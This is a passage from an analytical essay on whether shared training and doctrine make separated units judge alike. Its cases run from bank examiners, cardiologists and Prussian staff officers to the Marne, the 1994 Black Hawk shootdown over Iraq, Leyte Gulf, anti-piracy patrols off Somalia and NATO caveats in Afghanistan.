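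The shared courses were mostly voluntary conferences and seminars on specialised subjects, such as white-collar crime and property lending. Annual attendance fell from nearly 6,000 in 1995 to about 3,900 in 1998. The inspectors general thought the courses had this narrow role because each agency wanted to keep its own culture and approach to examinations. They reported that the FDIC and the Federal Reserve reserved and paid for places for state staff, but they did not say what share of state examiners took the courses.

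State and federal examiners had the same rules and attended some of the same seminars, but they had learned most of the job separately. The rotation therefore does not test whether people with the same education judge differently when they work for different employers. It does show that common rules and a modest amount of common training were not enough to make the examiners agree. One long shared course might have narrowed the gap, though the effect of local unemployment gives some reason to think it would not have eliminated it.

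### Doctors who move and doctors who share a hospital

Doctors who move take their education with them. In *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles*, the economist David Molitor (2018) followed American cardiologists who moved between regions. Some regions use invasive treatment for heart attacks much more often than others, even for similar patients. Cardiologists who started in the same region and later moved to different ones had practised alike before they left. In the first year after the move, each cardiologist's rate of invasive treatment moved toward the new region's rate by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points for every point of difference between the two regions, and it changed no further after that.

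Suppose the figure is 0.7, the middle of this range, and two cardiologists leave a region where the rate is 50%, one for a region at 40% and the other for a region at 60%. They would end up at about 43% and 57%, or 14 points apart. Two others who moved from regions at 40% and 60% to the region at 50% would end up at about 47% and 53%, only 6 points apart. In this example, working in the same place now makes cardiologists more alike than having worked in the same place before.

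However, Molitor's result does not directly measure the effect of training. Cardiologists who had worked in the same region may have trained in several others. Their new surroundings also differed in more than colleagues, since they included equipment and hospital capacity. A cardiologist may treat more patients invasively because the new hospital has the facilities for it, without having changed their mind about who needs the treatment.

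In *Returns to Physician Human Capital* (2010), Joseph Doyle, Steven Ewer and Todd Wagner studied nearly 30,000 patients at a hospital that randomly assigned them to teams of doctors from two academic institutions, one ranked much higher than the other. Both institutions' teams used the same building and support staff. Stays cost 10% to 25% less for patients of the higher-ranked institution's teams, mainly because the other teams ordered more tests and took longer to order them. The difference was greatest for serious conditions. Health outcomes were no better with one institution than with the other.

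So working in the same hospital did not remove the differences these doctors brought with them. Training may not be the only cause of these differences, because the higher-ranked institution could choose among stronger applicants. The doctors also kept working in teams from their own institution, where colleagues could reinforce what they had learned.

### When training prevails over the workplace

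That arrangement may explain why Doyle's doctors kept their habits while Molitor's cardiologists quickly lost most of theirs. A cardiologist who moves joins an established team, whereas a team from one institution can keep its own way of working even in another organisation's building. The two studies measured different decisions, so this is only a plausible reading. If it is right, a single graduate of a training programme who joins an established team will probably adapt to it, while a team hired mostly from that programme is more likely to bring the programme's habits with it.

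How much freedom people have from their employer probably matters as well. The president appoints federal judges for life, and the Supreme Court reviews fewer than 1% of circuit court decisions, so once the economics course had persuaded a judge, few people could undo its effect. State bank examiners work for governments that would bear the consequences if a local bank closed. Utility commissioners have more power than most employees, but some must win elections. Employees whose managers can overrule them have less freedom than a federal judge.

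The economics course moved judges' votes against agencies by about half a standard deviation, while a switch of supervisor moved bank ratings by about a third of one. These figures don't show which influence is stronger in general, because the first is relative to variation in votes and the second to variation in one bank's ratings over time. The judges also had two weeks of teaching aimed at the kind of reasoning they would need, whereas the examiners' shared seminars were a minor part of their education.

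Training also needs to be relevant to the decision. Appeals judges changed their votes on regulation but not detectably on other subjects, and the utility commissions had learned a method for calculating the figure they had to set. A general education in a field might have less effect. Even a relevant principle can leave room for disagreement, since the trial judges could have used economics to justify either more imprisonment or less.

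Researchers could use the bank rotation to make the missing comparison between training and employer if they knew which examiners had taken which courses. They could then check whether state and federal examiners who had attended the same course gave the same bank more similar ratings than those who had not, and whether that similarity persisted when local unemployment rose. Because examiners and their agencies choose who attends, it would be better to study courses with more applicants than places, as Manne's had. On its *Examiner Education* page, FFIEC still invites state agencies to apply early because places may be limited.

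## Military units under one command

The Prussian army worked unusually hard to make its officers judge alike while apart. After Napoleon crushed it in 1806, the reformer Gerhard von Scharnhorst gave it a permanent general staff and overhauled the education of its officers. The reformers couldn't count on finding a commander as able as Napoleon, so they tried to teach a whole group of officers to do what he had done. Half a century later the need for shared judgement was greater, because armies had grown too large for any general to see all of his own battle.

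### How the general staff taught judgement

Officers competed by examination for a three-year course at the war academy in Berlin, and the best graduates joined the general staff on probation. Helmuth von Moltke, its chief from 1857 to 1888, took officers on staff rides through the countryside, where he described an imaginary enemy and asked each officer what orders he would give. Moltke also set written problems, criticised the answers, and explained his own solutions. After enough of this training, an officer had a fair idea of what Moltke would think of a plan Moltke had never seen.

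Staff officers periodically returned to the troops, which spread the staff's habits through the army. Each army and corps commander also had a staff officer as his chief of staff, so if two headquarters lost contact, each still had at least one senior officer with the same schooling. The Germans continued to value shared study. An American who attended a German officers' course in the Hitler years recalled in American Heritage that the German students stayed together for the full two years. Schooling may not be the only reason staff officers thought alike, though, because the examination and the probation also removed officers whose thinking didn't suit the staff.

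*Mission command*, which the Germans later called *Auftragstaktik*, means giving subordinates the aim of an operation and leaving the method to them. For example, a commander ordered to seize a bridge so that the enemy can't escape should block a ford instead if the enemy starts crossing there. The US Army drew on this tradition when it adopted the statements of intent that Shattuck tested. German officers could depart from an order if the situation had changed fundamentally, but each had to decide for himself whether it had. That depends partly on what counts as a fundamental change, so two officers with the same reports could decide differently.

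### The converging armies of 1866

When Prussia fought Austria in 1866, Moltke spread three armies along more than 200 miles of frontier, because several railways could deliver them faster than one. They were to march separately into Bohemia and meet in front of the enemy. If one army came late, the Austrians could beat the others before it arrived.

Not all the commanders handled this risk the same way. On 27 June two corps of the Crown Prince's army met the Austrians at different exits from the mountains. Karl von Steinmetz fought his way through at Nachod. At Trautenau, Adolf von Bonin turned down help from the nearby Guards, and the Austrians drove him back that evening.

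On 2 July Prince Frederick Charles, who commanded another of the armies, learned that a large Austrian force was close by, near the fortress of Königgrätz. He decided to attack at dawn and asked the Crown Prince for part of his army to cover the flank. Moltke wanted all of that army and got the king's approval late that night. Riders carried the order because the telegraph to the Crown Prince wasn't working. Under the order, the Crown Prince was to move against the Austrian flank with his whole force, and his staff were to work out the arrangements. About 100,000 men set out the next morning. In the early afternoon their leading troops broke into the Austrian position, and Prussia won the battle.

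Common training probably helped such a short order move so many people. But the two princes converged on the same plan because Moltke overruled Frederick Charles, who would have settled for much less help. Historians also doubt whether 1866 counts as mission command, since the army had not yet officially adopted the idea. Moltke's written instructions for senior commanders came in 1869.

### Steinmetz and the sound of the guns

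In the summer of 1870 Steinmetz, aged 73, commanded the First Army against France. He had studied at the war academy in the 1820s, and his victories in 1866 had made him famous for attacking. Moltke planned to hold the French on the river Saar, with the Second Army in front of them and the First on their flank, while the Third advanced towards their rear. Steinmetz knew his part in the plan but marched south early, across roads that the Second Army needed.

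This brought one of his divisions, under Georg von Kameke, to Saarbrücken on 6 August. Kameke found that the French had left the heights beside the town and concluded that they were retreating. But a French corps was waiting on a strong ridge a little further on, at Spicheren, and he attacked it with a single division.

Generals from the German First and Second Armies heard the guns and marched to help, many without waiting for orders. Marshal Bazaine had several French divisions within reach, but none arrived in time to affect the battle. The French withdrew that night, although the Germans had lost nearly 5,000 men, more than the French had.

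Spicheren is probably the best evidence in the Prussian record that doctrine can align separate units before a superior steps in. Within hours, generals from different armies had all decided to join the battle. However, Kameke had started it by mistake, and it wrecked Moltke's plan. Ten days later, at Mars-la-Tour, the corps commander Constantin von Alvensleben attacked what he took for a French rearguard but faced most of the enemy's main army. Officers taught to pursue a retreating enemy may be too quick to assume the enemy is retreating. That would make this a shared error, but two cases can't prove it.

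The historian Michael Howard thought Moltke's own subordinates were more likely than the French to upset his plans. Moltke was more forgiving, at least in print, and wrote that a tactical victory seldom fails to fit into a strategic plan. Steinmetz tested his patience again at Gravelotte on 18 August, when he sent guns and cavalry across a ravine into heavy fire. Moltke had wanted the First Army to hold back until the Second had engaged the far end of the French line. Steinmetz lost his command in September. Yet when one of his own brigade commanders attacked without orders outside Metz on 14 August, Steinmetz had been furious and had tried to stop the battle. Even a commander who took liberties with the orders he received could disagree with a subordinate about when initiative was justified.

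### Kluck and Bülow on the Marne

In August 1914 three German armies swung through Belgium and northern France to get round the French left. *Mission Command During the War of Movement in World War I* (Sonnenberger, 2014) argues that this plan required a different balance between initiative and coordination than the war of 1870 had. At first the high command placed the outermost army, Alexander von Kluck's First, under Karl von Bülow, who commanded the neighbouring Second (*Timeline*, a chronology of the campaign's command problems). Late in August it gave Kluck his independence.

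From then on their only common superior was Moltke's nephew, also called Helmuth von Moltke, whose headquarters in Luxembourg was about 150 miles from Kluck's. His predecessor, Alfred von Schlieffen, had imagined a modern commander in a comfortable chair, following his armies on a map and telephoning encouragement to their generals. The equipment wasn't good enough for that. According to *The Auftragstaktik Problem*, the cavalry divisions' radios had a very limited range, and the cavalry commanders disliked them.

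On 30 August Kluck believed that he was close to winning. His troops had found coats, boots and ammunition that the British had dumped as they retreated. Tuchman says in *The Guns of August* that this confirmed his view that they were beaten. A division he had lent to Bülow also reported that the French were fleeing, and Kluck turned south-east to catch them. On 2 September Moltke told him to follow behind Bülow and guard the flank towards Paris, but Kluck was a day's march ahead, so obeying would have meant waiting while the enemy escaped. Reasoning as mission command had taught him to, he decided that he could serve Moltke's purpose better by going on. He didn't know how large a force the French had gathered near Paris, and on 5 September that force ran into the troops guarding his flank.

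Kluck turned his army round to face this attack and took back two corps that had been fighting beside Bülow. A gap of roughly 30 miles opened between the German armies, and British and French troops began to move into it. Kluck thought he could win his own battle before the gap mattered. Bülow, whose flank was now exposed, thought both armies had to pull back and close up. Kluck was applying the familiar lesson that an army should strike the enemy's flank, and Bülow the equally familiar one that it must protect its own. Their chiefs of staff both came from the general staff, but neither could see the other's battle.

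On 8 September Moltke sent a lieutenant colonel, Richard Hentsch, to visit the armies by car. He gave Hentsch his instructions orally. Hentsch later said they authorised him to order a retreat if he thought it necessary, while Moltke said they only authorised him to direct a retreat already under way. When Bülow learned the next morning that the enemy was crossing the Marne into the gap, he began to withdraw. Hentsch drove on to Kluck's headquarters, where the chief of staff, Hermann von Kuhl, protested that the First Army was winning. Hentsch invoked Moltke's authority, and Kluck retreated too.

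A history of the battle reproduced on the blog *El labrador y la serpiente* (2020) describes a school of German officers and writers who blamed Hentsch for throwing away a victory. The German official history spent about fifty pages on his mission. Kluck's leading troops had been only 30 kilometres from Paris, but he might well have lost his army if he had stayed, since Bülow was already leaving. The two commanders shared a doctrine but had different local information, and they reached opposite decisions. They retreated together because Hentsch, a junior officer, spoke for their superior.

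### Leavenworth graduates as strangers

The US Army's school at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas borrowed much of its teaching from the Germans, including map problems and staff rides. When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, it had only a few hundred officers with this education, and its army was about to expand many times. General John Pershing gave Leavenworth graduates many of the important staff posts in the expeditionary force in France. These graduates included Hugh Drum, chief of staff of the First Army, and George Marshall, one of its planners.

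In September 1918 these staffs moved about 600,000 men into position for the Meuse-Argonne offensive, mostly at night and in roughly two weeks, while part of the army was fighting at Saint-Mihiel. Timothy Nenninger, a historian of the early school, credits much of the graduates' success in working together to the school's common methods. They wrote orders in the same format and analysed problems in the same sequence, so an officer could read a stranger's plan without learning a new system.

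A common format didn't make every order clear. On 26 September the 79th Division stalled in front of the hill of Montfaucon. The 4th Division, in the neighbouring corps, had already passed the hill on one side, but it didn't cross the corps boundary to attack from the rear. The Americans took Montfaucon the next day, and officers argued for years about whether the First Army's order had called for the 4th Division to help.

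The American army grew from fewer than 200,000 people in 1939 to more than 8 million in 1945, so commanders had to build staffs out of officers who had never served together. In *America's School for War* (2010), a study of Leavenworth between the world wars, Peter Schifferle argues that they could do so quickly because Leavenworth had taught them the same procedures and the same way of solving problems. Almost every American corps commander in the war had been there. Parrish's review of the book adds that the army had designed this education for such an emergency, with regular officers as the framework for a mass mobilisation.

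Historians disagree about what the students learned. Jörg Muth, in *Command Culture* (2011), thinks that Leavenworth stifled them with approved "school solutions". Schifferle replies that students weren't unduly bound by these, and Parrish finds Schifferle more persuasive. If Muth is right, the graduates should have agreed mainly on problems that resembled the ones in class, whereas Schifferle's view implies that they should have agreed on new ones as well. Schifferle concedes that the school taught too little about supply and air power, so its graduates may have shared those weaknesses.

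The wartime army's success doesn't show how much the school contributed, because nearly all the corps commanders had attended it, leaving hardly anyone to compare them with. They also worked under a strong central command that often replaced generals who didn't fit in.

### British doctrine and its interpreters

The British army of the same period also had a written doctrine and a staff college. In *Raising Churchill's Army* (2000), David French rejects the old complaint that it had no doctrine. Its Field Service Regulations set out general principles, but the War Office left senior commanders free to interpret them and did little to impose one reading. Each commander then trained his troops in his own way.

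Differences in how formations interpreted doctrine mattered most when they had to fight together. For example, tank and infantry units from different divisions could arrive with different ideas about which should lead an attack, though both had followed the manual. Units that moved to a new commander had to learn his methods. After Bernard Montgomery took over the Eighth Army in North Africa in August 1942, he made his subordinates follow his interpretation of doctrine and removed some who he thought wouldn't. This made practice more uniform, but through the chain of command rather than through shared training and doctrine.

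The comparison with the Americans suggests that a book of principles does less to make people judge alike than years of working through the same cases with the same teachers. This conclusion is only tentative, because the armies differed in many other ways. Britain was already fighting while the Americans were still building divisions, and it had to train people with whatever equipment it had left. British officers had also attended common schools, though French's evidence implies that these did too little to give them a common interpretation.

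### Two helicopters over Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition protected Kurdish refugees in northern Iraq and barred Iraqi aircraft from the region. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters there in clear weather, killing all 26 people on board. The fighters, the helicopters and the radar plane meant to track both belonged to one task force with one set of written rules. According to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a report by congressional auditors, the task force had flown for over 1,000 days and 50,000 hours without a major accident.

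But over those three years, each unit had developed its own version of the rules. Leveson, Allen and Storey trace many of the differences, including those below, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model of Accidents*.

| Common rule | What units did |
|---|---|
| Fighters search the zone before any other coalition aircraft enters | Helicopters often went in first, under an official exception that the fighter pilots didn't know about |
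| Aircraft change radio frequency and identification code on entering the zone | Helicopters kept the frequency and code used outside it |
| One controller on the radar plane hands aircraft over to another as they enter the zone | The first controller kept the helicopters, which usually stayed near the border |

There were reasons for these habits. The Black Hawks lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios, and the task force commander later testified that staff had described the helicopters' use of the outside frequency to him as a safety measure. Keeping helicopters with one controller avoided two handovers on a short trip. But Eflein's *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations* explains that on 14 April the Black Hawks were flying deeper into Iraq than usual, to introduce a new commander to Kurdish and United Nations representatives. The radar plane's crew was on its first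 mission of the deployment.

Even two fighter squadrons under the same commander had different information. The leader of the F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get the helicopters' schedules because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to encounter them. The F-15 pilots didn't fly such missions, and their leader hadn't asked for the schedules. The task force commander flew with the F-16s, saw the schedules at their briefings and assumed that everyone had them.

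Two minutes after entering the zone, the lead F-15 pilot picked up a slow aircraft on radar. He asked for its electronic identification and got a friendly signal for about a second, then nothing. He reported the contact twice to the radar plane, but nobody there told him it might be friendly. Each pilot made one pass, too fast and too far away to see the markings. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks that made them look like the Hind helicopters Iraq flew, and the leader identified them as Hinds. He asked his wingman to confirm, and the wingman answered "tally two". The leader took this as agreement, but the wingman later testified that he had only meant he could see two helicopters.

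### How local drift works

Scott Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour who had survived friendly fire, explains the accident in his book *Friendly Fire* (2000). His publisher, Princeton University Press, quotes him defining "practical drift" as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". *Local drift* here means this process.

Snook describes it in stages. Planners first write rules for the worst case, in which every unit depends closely on the others. Once the operation begins, the units seldom need one another, so many of the rules look like wasted effort. Each unit drops or adapts them, and because nothing goes wrong, newcomers learn the local habit as normal. Then, on an unusual day, the units come together. Each acts on its own habits while assuming that the others still follow the original rules. The F-15 pilots, for example, could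 reasonably think the zone was empty of friendly helicopters, since the rules required fighters to go in first.

On this account, shared training can make matters worse once practice has changed. It gives people confidence in what a distant colleague will do, and they keep that confidence after it is no longer justified.

Snook's critics accept much of this but question some details. Snook attributes the missing handover partly to a broken computer terminal, which had forced the two controllers to sit apart. Leveson and colleagues reply that controllers usually did not hand over the helicopters even when they sat side by side. They also place more blame on the commanders for failing to monitor whether local habits remained safe.

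GAO found evidence that is harder to explain by drift. The rules required the fighter pilots to report an unknown aircraft to an officer on board the radar plane, who had the authority to stop an attack. The pilots knew this rule but didn't contact him. About a week earlier, other F-15 pilots at first ignored an officer in the same role who told them to break off an intercept, and the director of operations then repeated the reporting rule. A member of the Air Force's investigation thought that pilots might not usually have made such reports, which fits Snook's theory. But officials in the operation blamed poor discipline, and one thought that rivalry with the F-16 pilots might have encouraged a rush to shoot. Competition may therefore lead people to ignore a rule they all know.

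### What dramatic cases leave out

The F-15 case also shows why accidents are poor evidence of how often local drift does harm. Investigators examined 14 April in extraordinary detail, and one official counted more than 130 mistakes, but nobody examined the safe days that closely. If controllers had kept information about helicopters to themselves on most of those days too, the habit would have preceded hundreds of successful flights as well as the accident. Staff must sometimes depart from a bad rule to stay safe, and Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher quoted in *Rasmussen and practical drift*, argues that good outcomes may follow as many departures from procedure as accidents do.

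The military record is also skewed towards dramatic cases. Historians remember Königgrätz because the armies met and the Marne because they drew apart, but they have not written about the thousands of ordinary days when separated commanders agreed. Outcomes also affect how commanders are judged. Steinmetz's eagerness to attack made him a hero in 1866 and a nuisance in 1870. Participants had reasons to shape their accounts too, since the F-15 pilots faced possible criminal charges and Hentsch had to answer for a lost campaign.

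The greater difficulty in applying these cases to separate organisations is that the units had a common superior. The elder Moltke enlarged Frederick Charles's plan, the high command removed Steinmetz, and Hentsch carried the younger Moltke's authority to Kluck. Over Iraq, the officer on the radar plane could have stopped the attack, and the Air Force's investigators concluded that he knew about the intercept. Subordinates may also take risks because they expect a superior to correct their mistakes. Units of a single country's forces rarely lack a common superior, though at Leyte Gulf in 1944 two American fleets had no common commander nearer than Washington.

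## Military forces without a common commander

The two American fleets at Leyte Gulf belonged to one navy but answered to different theatre commands. Admiral William Halsey's Third Fleet, which had the fast aircraft carriers and the newest battleships, reported to Admiral Chester Nimitz in Hawaii. Vice Admiral Thomas Kinkaid's Seventh Fleet, which was landing an army on the Philippine island of Leyte, reported to General Douglas MacArthur. Washington had divided the Pacific into separate commands in 1942, partly because the Navy wouldn't entrust its main fleet to a general. MacArthur and Nimitz both reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a committee, so the first individual with authority over both admirals was President Roosevelt, as Coleman (2006) points out in *Halsey at Leyte Gulf*.

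MacArthur also forbade Kinkaid to communicate directly with Halsey. Their messages had to pass through a radio station on the island of Manus, which was overloaded with traffic once the battle began, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Calmness, Courage, and Efficiency*.

The Japanese navy planned to destroy the landing ships by attacking from two sides. Vice Admiral Takeo Kurita would bring the strongest battleships through San Bernardino Strait, north of Leyte, while a smaller force came through Surigao Strait to the south. Vice Admiral Jisaburo Ozawa would use his aircraft carriers as bait far to the north. Halsey didn't know that the carriers had few planes left.

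### The message about Task Force 34

On 24 October Halsey's planes attacked Kurita all day and sank one of the two largest battleships in the world. That afternoon Halsey sent a plan in case Kurita kept coming. Four battleships, five cruisers and 14 destroyers "will be formed" as Task Force 34, which would block San Bernardino Strait. Halsey meant they would form if he gave the order. He hadn't addressed the message to Kinkaid, but Kinkaid's radio operators picked it up, and Kinkaid thought the force was on its way to the strait. So did Nimitz, who had received the message directly. At 5.10 p.m. Halsey explained by voice radio that the force would form "when directed", but the Seventh Fleet didn't hear him, as the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-038-2* recounts.

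By then the situation had changed. Kurita had turned west at about 4 p.m., and Halsey's pilots were reporting far more damage than they had done. At 4.40 American planes found Ozawa's carriers. The British Naval Staff's *Battle Summary No. 40, Battle for Leyte Gulf* (1947) uses extracts from Halsey's own dispatch to set out the options he considered:

- leave Task Force 34 at the strait and attack Ozawa with the carriers;
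- keep the whole fleet off the strait;
- take the whole fleet north.

Halsey thought it unsound to divide his fleet, and waiting would have left the Japanese carriers free to act, so he chose to take the whole fleet north. He reasoned that Kurita might get through the strait but couldn't win with such damaged ships, and that the Third Fleet could return in time to undo any harm. Kurita had turned east again at 5.15.

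At 8.24 p.m. Halsey told Kinkaid that he was "proceeding north with 3 groups to attack enemy carrier force at dawn". He had only three groups with him because his fourth carrier group had left to refuel. The battleships that might have become Task Force 34 were sailing within those three groups. But Kinkaid believed that Task Force 34 already existed as a separate force, so he took the message to mean that it was staying behind.

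Several of Halsey's own officers saw the danger. Night-flying scouts reported that Kurita was heading for the strait again and that the strait's navigation lights were on. Two of Halsey's admirals contacted the flagship, but his staff dismissed their concerns. His intelligence officer wanted to wake him, but gave up when the chief of staff replied that Halsey hadn't slept for 48 hours and had already overruled one dissenter. On another ship, Captain Arleigh Burke twice drafted a warning for Vice Admiral Marc Mitscher, the carrier commander, to send. Mitscher refused both times, saying of Halsey, "He has all the information."

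Kurita passed through San Bernardino Strait at around midnight. Kinkaid had sent a flying boat to look there as a precaution, but it missed him. All six of Kinkaid's battleships were at Surigao Strait, where they and his smaller ships almost wiped out the southern Japanese force before dawn. Kinkaid's chief of staff, Captain Richard Cruzen, remarked only as that battle ended that nobody had asked Halsey directly whether Task Force 34 was guarding San Bernardino Strait. Kinkaid sent the question at once, but it was delayed at Manus for more than two hours.

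Shortly before 7 a.m., lookouts on a group of six small escort carriers saw the masts of Kurita's Japanese battleships on the horizon. Only after that did Kinkaid receive Halsey's answer that Task Force 34 was with him. Kinkaid began calling for help. Japanese operators intercepted one message he sent in plain English, and Kurita had it before Halsey did. The escort carriers' planes and a handful of destroyers fought so hard that Kurita broke off at about 9.25, but more than a thousand Americans died. Halsey turned his battleships south at about 11, when they were 42 miles from Ozawa's carriers. They arrived too late to catch Kurita, so they missed both battles.

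### Why neither admiral checked

Kinkaid had two messages that seemed to support each other, he was preparing for a night battle, and a question sent through Manus could take hours. But the stakes justified asking, because even if he was 95% sure that Halsey had covered the strait, he still faced a one in twenty chance of losing the landing fleet.

Halsey had sent Kinkaid neither the plan nor the correction, so he had little reason to suspect that Kinkaid was relying on them. Kinkaid had told him that afternoon where the Seventh Fleet's battleships were going, and the Naval Staff concluded that Halsey knew only the escort carriers would stand between Kurita and the landing. Yet when the calls for help came the next morning, Halsey thought Kinkaid should have seen Kurita coming and assumed he had more than enough ships to repel him. Halsey didn't know how little armour-piercing ammunition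 Kinkaid's battleships had left, though historians still disagree about how serious the shortage was.

Halsey and Kinkaid had both graduated from the Naval Academy at Annapolis, Halsey in 1904 and Kinkaid in 1908, and had later studied at the Naval War College. Their generation had grown up on the victories of Horatio Nelson and the books of Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American officer who taught that a navy should keep its fleet together and seek a decisive battle. Halsey wrote that attack was the one principle "burned into my brain". In October 1942 Kinkaid commanded carriers under Halsey near the Santa Cruz Islands and received the order "Attack--repeat--attack!"

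Kinkaid could have used this knowledge to predict what Halsey would do. The doctrine they had both learned favoured taking the whole fleet against the enemy's carriers, and everything he knew of Halsey's temperament suggested that Halsey would do so. Instead he expected Halsey to divide the fleet, though many officers of their generation considered dividing a fleet a mistake. His later remark that each of them had his mission "very clearly stated" suggests that he thought they understood the operation the same way. Familiarity may have made him too sure of this. But Nimitz and Admiral Ernest King in Washington misread the plan too, so the wording alone could explain Kinkaid's mistake. The three admirals' agreement need not have come from common training, since anyone who reads English could have taken "will be formed" as they did.

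Similarly, the Japanese vice admirals Shoji Nishimura and Kiyohide Shima took separate forces into Surigao Strait about 45 minutes apart. They had graduated in the same naval academy class in 1911, and each knew that the other was coming, but they made no joint plan. Shima arrived to find Nishimura's ships burning and turned back.

### Wording, orders or divided command

Historians have to explain both why Halsey left the strait and why Kinkaid didn't know.

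Halsey's orders largely explain his departure. Nimitz had told him to cover the landing, but added that if he had a chance to destroy a major part of the enemy fleet, "such destruction becomes the primary task". MacArthur told him that covering the operation was "essential and paramount", but Halsey didn't report to MacArthur. Coleman therefore thinks that Halsey's superiors should have expected his decision.

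Halsey's temperament probably mattered as well, because another admiral had made the opposite choice four months earlier. In June 1944 Raymond Spruance commanded largely the same ships, also under Nimitz, while American troops landed on Saipan. When the Japanese carriers approached, he kept his fleet near the landing in case part of the enemy force got behind him. His pilots and gunners shot down hundreds of aircraft, but six of the nine Japanese carriers escaped. Spruance had trained in the same navy and schools as Halsey, so their training evidently allowed either choice. The comparison doesn't isolate temperament, though, because Halsey had heard other admirals criticise Spruance for letting the carriers go, and his own orders gave more weight to destroying them. Halsey later said he wished he and Spruance had fought each other's battles.

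None of this explains why Kinkaid did not know that Halsey had taken all his battleships north. If Halsey's evening message had said so, Kinkaid would have had about ten hours to move the escort carriers or watch the strait more closely. Clearer wording alone might have prevented the surprise, though not Halsey's departure.

Divided command made it harder to correct the wording. Halsey blamed the arrangement after the war, while Kinkaid said that a single commander would have been no better than two. Both men had reputations to protect. Coleman considers divided command more important than Halsey's decision, and *Tarnished Victory* blames the Joint Chiefs for keeping the division when they had chances to end it. Divided command also affected the planning, because Halsey and Nimitz took part in few joint sessions and mostly sent representatives to those. By contrast, Rear Admiral Jesse Oldendorf,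 who commanded Kinkaid's ships at Surigao Strait, had his senior commanders aboard that afternoon to review the plan in detail.

But a common superior wouldn't necessarily have caught the mistake, since Nimitz, Halsey's superior, shared it. Nor did a single chain of command help the worried officers inside the Third Fleet. MacArthur's ban on direct messages may have done more damage than the divided command itself. Two independent commanders can still talk to each other, and a quick exchange at 9 p.m. would have exposed the misunderstanding, so Kinkaid would have known the strait was open. It would probably have come too late to close the strait, because according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, Task Force 34 could no longer have got there ahead of Kurita by the time the scouts reported him.

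### The patrols against Somali pirates

Navies off Somalia also lacked a common commander but did much better. From 2008, when pirates were seizing merchant ships in the Gulf of Aden, NATO, the European Union and a US-led coalition called the Combined Maritime Forces each sent warships. China, India, Russia and others sent their own, under national command. In December 2008 officers began to meet regularly in Bahrain to share information and divide up the work. Navies took responsibility for different stretches of a marked corridor that merchant ships used through the gulf. Crews could contact one another through Mercury, an unclassified chat system. China, India and Japan later coordinated their convoy timetables.

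Sarah Percy (2016), in *Counter-Piracy in the Indian Ocean*, describes the counter-piracy effort as a network rather than a hierarchy, in which naval officers relied on regular contact and familiar ways of working. Gebhard and Smith (2015), in *The Two Faces of EU–NATO Cooperation*, similarly found that EU and NATO officers worked out informal arrangements when a dispute involving Turkey and Cyprus made official cooperation difficult. The two organisations had headquarters on the same site at Northwood, near London.

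Common naval practice probably made this easier. Officers who already used similar signals, charts and reporting formats could spend their meetings deciding who would patrol where. This explanation is particularly plausible for the EU and NATO ships because many of them came from the same navies, but that also means the two forces weren't really separate organisations.

Shared training explains less about why China and Russia cooperated, since their navies hadn't trained in NATO's schools. But all the countries involved wanted their cargo to arrive, and no government lost anything when another country's frigate chased off a pirate. The work was also fairly easy to divide, because a warship could patrol its own stretch of sea without knowing exactly what its neighbour was doing. When a tanker sent a distress call, there was little doubt about what to do.

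Cooperation was less impressive when the case was unclear or governments disagreed. In November 2008, shortly before the Bahrain meetings began, an Indian frigate sank what its crew took for a pirate mother ship. The vessel was a Thai trawler that pirates had hijacked, and most of the fishermen were still aboard. Better communication might have prevented the sinking.

The navies were free to talk to each other but still treated prisoners differently. In March 2009 a German frigate in the EU operation captured nine suspected pirates, who were handed over to Kenya for trial. The next month a Dutch frigate under NATO caught seven and let them go, because NATO had no policy for detaining them. The two crews could have agreed on how to recognise a pirate and still acted differently, because their legal powers depended on the organisation they were sailing for.

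Attacks by Somali pirates fell from 237 in 2011 to 15 in 2013, according to the International Maritime Bureau, which collects reports from shipowners. Patrols can't explain the whole decline, since merchant ships had also begun to carry armed guards and to string barbed wire along their sides.

### NATO in Afghanistan

NATO's forces in Afghanistan formally had one commander. They also shared a headquarters in Kabul, technical standards and decades of joint exercises, but each government lent its troops to the commander on its own terms. Many attached *caveats*, which restricted where their soldiers could go or what they could do. A contingent usually also had a senior national officer who could refuse an order, which soldiers called playing the "red card".

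The political scientists David Auerswald and Stephen Saideman compared these arrangements in *NATO in Afghanistan* (2014). Germany largely confined its troops to the relatively quiet north and for years restricted their use of force to little more than self-defence. Canadian and British units were fighting heavy battles in the south and wanted reinforcements. A German officer might have agreed with a Canadian officer that a southern town needed help but lacked the authority to send troops.

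The most useful comparisons are of one army at different times. Early in the war in Afghanistan, Canadian commanders had to ask Ottawa for permission before many operations, but by 2006, when they were fighting in Kandahar, they had much more freedom. French troops mostly stayed around Kabul under President Jacques Chirac, but his successor, Nicolas Sarkozy, loosened the restrictions and sent soldiers to more dangerous areas in the east. Neither army had changed its officers' education much in those few years, so training can't easily explain these changes.

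Auerswald and Saideman's explanation starts with how countries are governed. In a coalition government, several parties have to approve a military mission, and the most reluctant one can demand restrictions in return for its support. A president, or a prime minister with a single-party majority, can decide more freely, so the restrictions depend more on that leader. Leaders who care mainly about whether the mission succeeds give commanders latitude, while those who worry more about what their troops might do or suffer keep tighter control.

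The theory doesn't fit every country neatly. Denmark had a coalition government but placed few limits on its soldiers, who took heavy losses for such a small force. The authors point out that coalition parties also differ in how willing they are to fight, and that right-leaning coalitions tended to impose fewer restrictions. They also considered public opinion and national military traditions, but thought these explained less of the pattern. It is hard to be sure how much each influence contributed, because there are only a couple of dozen countries to compare and several of the influences were often present together.

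Which domestic explanation is right doesn't matter much for the question of shared training. Officers with common standards can judge a situation alike, but their units won't act alike if their governments have different decision thresholds.

### Wellington and Blücher

In June 1815 the Duke of Wellington and the Prussian field marshal Gebhard von Blücher commanded separate armies in what is now Belgium, and neither could give the other orders. Wellington had learned to command in India and Spain and made most decisions himself, while Blücher relied heavily on August von Gneisenau, a chief of staff from the reformed Prussian army. The two armies shared no staff college or written doctrine, and Wellington's own army combined British, Dutch, Belgian and German troops.

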